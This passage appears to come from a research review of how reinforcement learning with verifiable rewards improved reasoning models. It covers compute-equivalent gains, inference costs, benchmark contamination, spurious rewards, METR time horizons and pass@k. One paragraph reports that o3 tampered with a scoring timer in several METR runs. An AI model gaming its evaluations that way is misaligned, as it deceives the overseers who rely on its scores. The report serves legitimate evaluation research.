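| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26x on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
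| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text, plus majority voting | Over 2,000x on two mathematics tests, over 6x on two science tests | 10% | Over 64x in mathematics, over 16x in science |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Many of these figures are lower bounds because the survey used other researchers' results and ran no experiments. For step-by-step prompting, it used results from Google's PaLM models. On some mathematics tests, prompting the model with 62 billion weights to show its working improved its scores more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights would have. Google had trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times the compute, and the gain from prompting was equivalent to at least that increase.

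The very large multiples come from narrow tests on which a bigger base model helped little, so InstructGPT's 3,900x does not mean that human feedback improved the model more overall than reasoning training improved o1. Ho and Berg consider the reasoning gain about as large as many of the earlier gains, but perhaps broader. GPT-4o had also already been trained to follow instructions and wrote out its reasoning, so the tenfold gain came on top of at least two of the methods in the table.

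Davidson and colleagues say that it is unclear how such gains combine or how they change with the size of the base model, and that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the factors and conclude that two rounds of reinforcement learning are equal to a hundredfold increase in pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a similar problem for pretraining methods, whose measured gains depend strongly on the amount of compute and on the model chosen for comparison. A factor of ten for 2024 base models may not apply to later ones.

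### Claude with thinking on and off

The tenfold estimate combines two changes, since o1 had more training than GPT-4o and also wrote much longer answers. Researchers can roughly separate the two with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can turn off its extended thinking while keeping the same weights. Ho and Berg compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off to training, and the gain from turning thinking on to longer answers.

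They found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2x from each.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a different conclusion from the same data. He pointed out that 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. Ho and Berg had also noticed this and put the difference at two to three times as many tokens, but they treated it as a source of uncertainty rather than correcting for it.

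Ord plotted scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale. The results for 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, so each doubling in length raised its score by about the same amount. Extending the line back to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers gives the score that 3.7 Sonnet would probably have reached with answers that short. Ord attributed the difference between that score and 3.5 Sonnet's to training, and any further gain to longer answers.

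| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet's. A straight line fits poorly near 0% or 100%, so the Mock AIME split is less reliable. However, Ord found that S-shaped curves also attributed more of the gain to longer answers.

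Most of the disagreement on MATH comes from the answers 3.7 Sonnet wrote with thinking off. A gain of 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in length is about 6 points per doubling. If those answers were twice as long as 3.5 Sonnet's, 3.7 Sonnet should have scored about 12 points higher, 6 from training and 6 from length. Ho and Berg's method credits all 12 to training, which gives training 35% of the total gain, compared with Ord's 18%. The remaining difference comes from averaging over tests and from measuring in compute instead of points. Ord's correction for length is reasonable, and it makes his estimate the better one of what 3.7 Sonnet gained without writing more.

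However, neither analysis isolates reinforcement learning on a fixed base. Ho and Berg assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic had described 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as an upgraded version of the earlier model. But according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page, that version of 3.5 Sonnet was announced on 22 October 2024, and the system card for 3.7 Sonnet mentions training data from the internet through November. Anthropic must therefore have trained the newer model on text collected after it released the older one. This could have been a short round of mid-training or a new pretraining run, and either would have changed the base. If the new text improved the model, reinforcement learning accounts for even less of the gain at equal length, as Ord notes.

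### Why the two contributions do not simply add up

Ord's percentages don't show that Anthropic could have got 82% of the MATH gain by letting the old model, 3.5 Sonnet, write for longer. Without the training, it might have used the extra tokens badly. Ord accepts this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, writing that reinforcement learning "unlocked" the productive use of much longer chains of thought.

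Listing all four combinations of training and length makes the difficulty clearer. These are Ord's MATH results, in points relative to 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Short answers | Answers about 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training (3.5 Sonnet) | 0 | Not measured |
| After reasoning training (3.7 Sonnet) | +6 | +34 |

Ord's calculation adds training first, for 6 points, and then length, for 28. Adding length first requires the missing score, which is 3.5 Sonnet's when it writes 30 times as much. If 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing from the extra length, training would account for all 34 points. If it gained 10 points, training would account for 24. The data fit any of these splits, so the share due to training depends on which change comes first.

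GPT-4o improves only slightly on AIME with majority voting, which suggests that the missing number is small in mathematics. This evidence is indirect, because voting spends extra tokens on more attempts rather than on longer thinking.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) more directly compares three successive versions of Olmo 3 on arithmetic problems, taken after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. The last version kept benefiting from additional tokens for longer than the other two. The researchers then gave each version the others' chains of thought and asked for a final answer. All three did about equally well with the same chain, and all three did better with chains from the reinforcement learning version.

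In that experiment, the later training improved what the model wrote more than its ability to use what was already written. This supports the view that training and length work together, since extra tokens help only if they contain useful steps. The experiment covered only arithmetic, and even the earliest version of the model had already learned from long worked examples, so a model like 3.5 Sonnet might have used the extra length less well.

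### What the longer answers cost

Running costs depend more on whether the gain survives with short answers than on what produced it. On Ho and Berg's reading, a customer could turn thinking off and keep about half of the improvement, measured in orders of magnitude of compute, while paying for two or three times as many tokens as before. On Ord's reading, a customer who kept answers at their old length would keep between 8% and 37% of the points gained, depending on the test.

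DeepLearning.AI's *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* lists 3.7 Sonnet's thinking tokens at $15 per million, the same price as its other output. At that price, a 1,000-token answer costs 1.5 cents and a 30,000-token answer costs 45 cents. Ord estimates that reasoning training added something like 1% to the cost of training the base for these early models, while the longer answers made each use up to 30 times as expensive. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for thinking tokens with every answer.

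A larger base model would also have cost more to run. If a developer split a tenfold increase in pretraining compute evenly between a bigger model and more text, the model would have about 3.2 times as many weights, and each token would cost roughly three times as much. That is far below a factor of 30, so for heavily used models the larger base could be cheaper in the long run, if the developer can afford to train it.

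Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how much thinking can substitute for training. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models needed about 111,000 tokens at one level of training compute and 1.6 million, or 14 times as many, at a tenth of that level. The paper's own estimate of the exchange rate is about 25 times. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain for 10 to 30 times as many tokens is close to that rate. Scores stopped rising beyond a certain length, so the substitution has a limit.

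Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but argues that the expense is temporary. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost fell by about two thirds. Developers had trained models to reason more concisely and smaller models to imitate larger ones.

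Epoch put the general decline in prices at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Its later, more careful estimate, in Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. A 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At 13-fold a year, falling prices would cancel out a thirtyfold increase in about 16 months. At fivefold, it would take just over two years.

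These declines apply to a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came only from using more expensive models. A developer that wants AI systems to help build their successors would presumably want the best available and pay for long answers rather than wait for the price to fall.

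Rising token use can also mean that models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a model uses twice as many tokens on a task that is twice as long, that fraction stays the same, so progress of this kind need not make AI labour uneconomic. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, although it illustrates the argument with invented data. The argument doesn't apply to the Claude comparison, because both models answered the same questions and the longer answers raised the cost per question.

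## Whether the scores hold on clean tests and outside mathematics and code

Converting a gain into compute or money makes sense only if the score measures ability. A score can also rise because the model saw the test problems in pretraining, learned in training to present answers in the expected way, or got lucky on a short test. Researchers found all of these effects in 2025, mostly in small Qwen models. The effects cast doubt on many published gains, but they can't explain R1's gain, which is too large and holds up too well on new problems. How far such gains extend beyond mathematics and code is less certain.

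### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the missing part word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%, despite being given only part of each question. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

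The table shows how often each model completed the problem exactly. AMC here means 83 problems from the AIME's qualifying competitions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and the exact completions disappear on them. The models' pretraining text therefore almost certainly contained many of the older problems. Some of the models' continuations also included worked solutions, which suggests that the text contained the answers too.

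Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have seen the problems before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps each, and separately on 700 with ten, and kept 300 of each length for testing. Because the answers often had long decimals, a right-or-wrong reward would almost never have been positive, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the same model before training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

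Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked problems, not mathematical strength, explain why Qwen models can improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because MATH-500 and the newer arithmetic test differ in more than age. Long arithmetic requires precision at every step, while many MATH-500 problems depend on choosing a good method. Training might encourage better choices even if the model hasn't memorised any answers. The experiment is better evidence that correct rewards can teach a Qwen model something it had not memorised.

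Leakage matters most for the AIME 2024 scores of the three runs on Qwen2.5-32B: DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek's smaller experiment. Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-weight model, but it probably saw much of the same text as the models they did test, so some of the runs' 47–50% scores could be recall. R1 has a different base, and its lead over V3 was larger on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. For o3, the closest equivalent is OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath solutions.

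### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much reinforcement learning depends on knowing the right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems each time, changing only the rule that assigned a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| An answer earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
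|---|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points | 10.2 points |
| A coin flip came up heads | 21.4 points | 10.2 points |
| It put something in the answer box | 13.8 points | 10.3 points |

The wrong answers were ones the model often gave, so rewarding them could still encourage mostly sound reasoning. That can't explain the gains from coin-flip rewards, which carry no information about the answer. GRPO also subtracts the group average from each reward, so the effects of random rewards should cancel out.

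The upward and downward pushes don't cancel because GRPO clips the relative change in each token's probability at about 20%. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach, so the clip never blocks an upward push, but it stops downward pushes at 68%. Over many coin-flip rewards, tokens that were already likely tend to become more so. A token at 50% doesn't drift this way because it can reach both of its limits, 40% and 60%.

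Writing Python code was one of the habits that became stronger in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, as one would expect from chance.

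Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" had much of the same effect without any training, raising accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model did not already tend to write useful code.

The random rewards were also much less useful for other model families. OLMo2-7B, from the generation before Olmo 3, started at 9.0% and improved significantly only when the rewards were correct. Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong rewards. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but scored 21% with code and 40% without. Rewarding wrong answers made it worse, but rewarding only wrong answers that contained no Python raised its score by 5.5 points.

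Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists three explanations: coding habits strengthened by the clip, leaked test problems, and the general strength of the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama also gained from uninformative rewards on two types of task, though it almost never wrote code, so coding habits can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. These results suggest that what the starting model can already do matters a great deal, whichever explanation is right.

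AIME 2025 is again the most useful comparison for the larger models. Rewards that did not depend on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards did clearly better. Magistral Medium, which was trained from a chat model outside the Qwen family, gained 43.7 points on the same test, and R1 scored 53 points above V3. Random rewards might behave differently on a larger base, but nothing in the Qwen results suggests an effect of that size. The Qwen results are a bigger problem for research that tests a new training method only on Qwen. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on these models need not reflect real improvement in ability.

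### Noise and low starting scores

Scores on a short test can be unreliable even if the test is clean. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made while generating text. On AIME 2024, scores varied between runs by 5 to 15 points, depending on the model. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8.

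The size of the seed effect is not surprising for a test with 30 questions. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, the standard deviation of its score in one run is

$$\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30}p_i(1-p_i)}$$

which can be as high as 9.1 percentage points. DeepSeek's averaging over 64 answers divides this figure by eight and leaves at most 1.1 points. Averaging does not remove the luck in which questions the examiners chose. A model that would solve 80% of all AIME-like questions could easily score 7 points higher or lower on a particular set of 30.

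This kind of noise could explain R1's small lead over R1-Zero or MiniMax's second-stage gain, but not gains of 40 points or more.

It does matter for many smaller projects. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models using the same software throughout, settings suited to each model, and ten seeds. The first two rows below start from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers.

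| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 30.7% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but a retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with researchers tuning their methods to the older test. Leaks of AIME 2024 problems into the training data could produce the same pattern, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model for both, could complete a fifth of those problems from memory.

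In a retest, the smaller version of Open-Reasoner-Zero scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 than the 17.9% its developers had reported, and most of the gain carried over to AIME 2025. This makes it less likely that leaked problems account for most of the larger version's 48.1%, though the retest did not include that version.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning gave more reliable gains than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025. But it was distilled from R1's worked examples, so its scores still depend on DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning.

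Retesting also shrinks the gains from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported too low a score for the starting model. In some cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model with proper settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly 15 points more than *Spurious Rewards* reported. Against that baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. These figures are rough because the two teams used different settings, but with the higher baseline, correct rewards give more than twice the gain of random ones.

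### Longer tasks

AIME questions and short coding problems are a narrow sample of what people use AI for. METR, a research non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, tests models on longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results,

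$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares old and new versions of its tasks and of the software that runs them. The ranges are confidence intervals.

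| Version | GPT-4o | Released o3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old software | 9.2 minutes (4.2–18.1) | 94 minutes (49–171) | 10 |
| Old tasks, new software | 6.0 minutes (2.8–12.4) | 78 minutes (39–150) | 13 |
| New tasks, old software | 6 minutes (3–12) | 116 minutes (72–192) | 19 |
| New tasks, new software | 5 minutes (3–10) | 119 minutes (73–201) | 24 |

The intervals for the two models never overlap, so o3 was clearly better, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The comparison omits o1, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came with o1 and how much with o3. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have roughly tripled in the about 11 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o and this o3.

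This is the best evidence that the progress extended beyond exam questions, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on a fixed base, because the released o3 probably had a newer base than GPT-4o. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction, made after these estimates, that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with a tenfold rise.

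Another limitation, which *How to game the METR plot* points out, is that METR had only 14 tasks in the range that matters most for models like o3, mainly cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar tasks, without making it better at other work of the same length. This could easily happen by accident, because such tasks can be checked automatically and are well suited to reinforcement learning.

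Automatic checks also gave o3 opportunities to cheat. According to OpenAI's o3 system card, METR detected attempts to exploit the scoring in about 1% of runs. In one task, which was to speed up GPU code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR counted these runs as failures, but a less careful evaluator might have recorded them as excellent results.

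Progress has also sped up on broader measures, but the timing only loosely matches the release of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general capability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview until five months later. Unreleased models can't have raised the best public score, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else started the acceleration.

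### Facts and hallucinations

Long reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned, so there is less reason to expect gains on factual questions. OpenAI's own results for o3 show a small gain on one factual test and a mixed result on another. The two tests are SimpleQA, which has about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about public facts about people. OpenAI reports how often each model was right and how often it hallucinated, meaning it stated something false. If both rates cover all the questions, as the figures suggest, the remainder is the share left unanswered.

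| Test and outcome | o1 | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 44% | 51% |
| SimpleQA: unanswered | 9% | 0% |
| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% |
| PersonQA: hallucinated | 16% | 33% |
| PersonQA: unanswered | 37% | 8% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1. Correct answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 17, so the share of answers that were correct fell from about 75% to 64%. The additional correct answers reflect either more knowledge or better guessing, but users had less reason to trust any particular answer. OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that the cause needs more research.

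One plausible cause is the reward, because RLVR typically scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. A model then loses nothing by guessing instead of answering "I don't know", and enough training on that rule should make it guess more. But the comparison can't isolate this effect, because OpenAI probably changed the base model as well as the training.

R1-0528, reportedly built on an unchanged base, also slipped slightly on SimpleQA while improving greatly in mathematics.

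### Writing and other work that people have to judge

Writing has no answer key, and the benchmark evidence that reinforcement learning improves it is weak. Epoch AI found little or no gain on a creative writing test, and R1's large gain on AlpacaEval may partly come from its training to score well with a similar judge.

The most favourable result comes from OpenAI, which reports that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. It says o3 did especially well in programming, business and consulting, and coming up with creative ideas. This suggests that some of the gains carry over to work that isn't checked automatically, but the announcement does not give the number of tasks or the error rates. The improvement is also smaller than on automatically checked tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where the December version of o3 made about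 45% fewer errors than o1.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, similarly reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR adds that its human completion times reflect someone new to a project, and that an experienced employee would often be faster.

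Progress may still be quick in other fields, even where performance is low. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared existing benchmarks and found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though the rates differed widely. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, compared with every seven months on METR's software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

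Researchers and commenters now disagree mostly about whether the gap between checkable and realistic work will grow. In the discussion under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one commenter guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on tasks that companies can score automatically, and every seven months on more realistic ones. Over two years, horizons would grow 64- to 256-fold on the first kind and about elevenfold on the second. METR's main series can't be used to test this guess because its tasks are scored automatically, and by May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. A test would require scoring successive models on the same work, both automatically and by a more realistic standard.

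## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones likelier

Training can improve a model's results on new, clean problems by enabling it to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. To tell the two apart, they let the base model attempt each problem hundreds of times and see which ones it can solve. The first large study of this kind, in April 2025, found almost only sharpening. Later experiments found both effects, depending on how well the base model already did and which problems it trained on.

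### Hundreds of attempts at one problem

If a base model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, reinforcement learning did not create that ability from nothing, even if it made the model much more reliable. Pass@k with a large $k$ is therefore a rough measure of what a base model can already do. After reinforcement learning, it can fall even while pass@1 rises steeply, as a test with only two problems shows.

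| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

In 256 attempts, the base model solves A with probability $1-0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%, and B with probability $1-0.99^{256}$, or 92.4%. The trained model is practically certain to solve A but never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, its success rate is twenty times the base model's with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 48 attempts and is about twice as successful with 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes falling pass@k scores to training that pushes the success rate on some problems towards certainty and on others towards zero.

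In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. If training had lowered the success rate on B to 0.1% instead of zero, pass@256 on B would have dropped from 92% to 23%. That would look like a lost ability, although the model would only have become less likely to solve B. Similarly, a rise from 0.1% to 5% would look like a new ability.

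Models can also get answers right by guessing. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. On a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance. Models don't guess evenly, but a high pass@1024 on these tests is weak evidence of ability unless someone also reads the reasoning.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

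Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that various groups had trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B, on six tests ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. They also tested two programming models and one that solves geometry problems from images, all trained from models that had already had some post-training. Each starting model and its RLVR-trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples.

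The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts ($k=128$). DAPO's model and Oat-Zero started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but eventually fell behind.

The base models could solve almost every problem that the trained models could. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model did not.

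To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. In a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had 25 such problems and solved at least 24 of them by valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the base could sometimes answer without working, the base had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. They also left out one problem for the base because its working was ambiguous. The programming results support the view that the base's correct answers weren't lucky, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. However, the base may have recalled some of its valid reasoning, because Qwen2.5 models had probably seen some AIME 2024 problems in pretraining. This would raise the base's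 score at large $k$.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its scores on 821 competition problems that they had held back from training.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In a comparison on the same problems, three other algorithms, including PPO, finished with pass@256 slightly above the base model's, so reinforcement learning does not always lower it. But none of the six algorithms compared raised it by even one point.

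One suspected cause of the difference in pass@k is that trained models give less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lack of variety explains only part of the difference.

DeepSeek had distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B by fine-tuning it on R1's worked solutions. The resulting model scored well above its base at every $k$, while Oat-Zero, trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that a student can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, whereas current RLVR keeps a model within the limits of its base. But R1 came from reinforcement learning on a much larger base, V3-Base. The comparison shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn from R1 what it did not learn through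 its own reinforcement learning. It does not show whether R1 exceeded the limits of V3-Base.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that ordinary pass@k gives base models too much credit, because they often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and the DAPO model trained from it, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

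Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read themselves, so they used a small DeepSeek reasoning model to judge each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the judgements to be favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised. There was little difference on MATH-500 and the AMC problems, because the base model also found valid solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its being trained only on mathematics problems with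 integer answers.

The AIME results conflict with the manual check by Yue and colleagues, who found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare correct answers. That check covered only a handful of AIME problems and a smaller model, so the evidence from Wen and colleagues is broader. However, they used a reasoning model as the judge, and it may have wrongly marked a base model's brief working as incomplete.

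They also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning and } \ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for flawed reasoning,}$$

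where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly, with $\alpha$ at 90% and $\beta$ at 10%. Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

The proof is consistent with the sharpening view, because if $p_c$ is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce and the formula gives no way for any to appear. In practice, the shift toward correct reasoning is also far from complete. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

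### Longer training and harder problems

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve if training continues for long enough. Wen and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore properly. The gains in *ProRL* came mainly on artificial reasoning tasks that the starting model did badly on, and Liu and colleagues accept that pass@k can fall on other tasks.

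In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested both longer training and harder problems on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They divided a set of competition problems by how often the model solved them, then trained separate copies of the model on the easy problems, the hard ones and the full set. The table gives pass@128 after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
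|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

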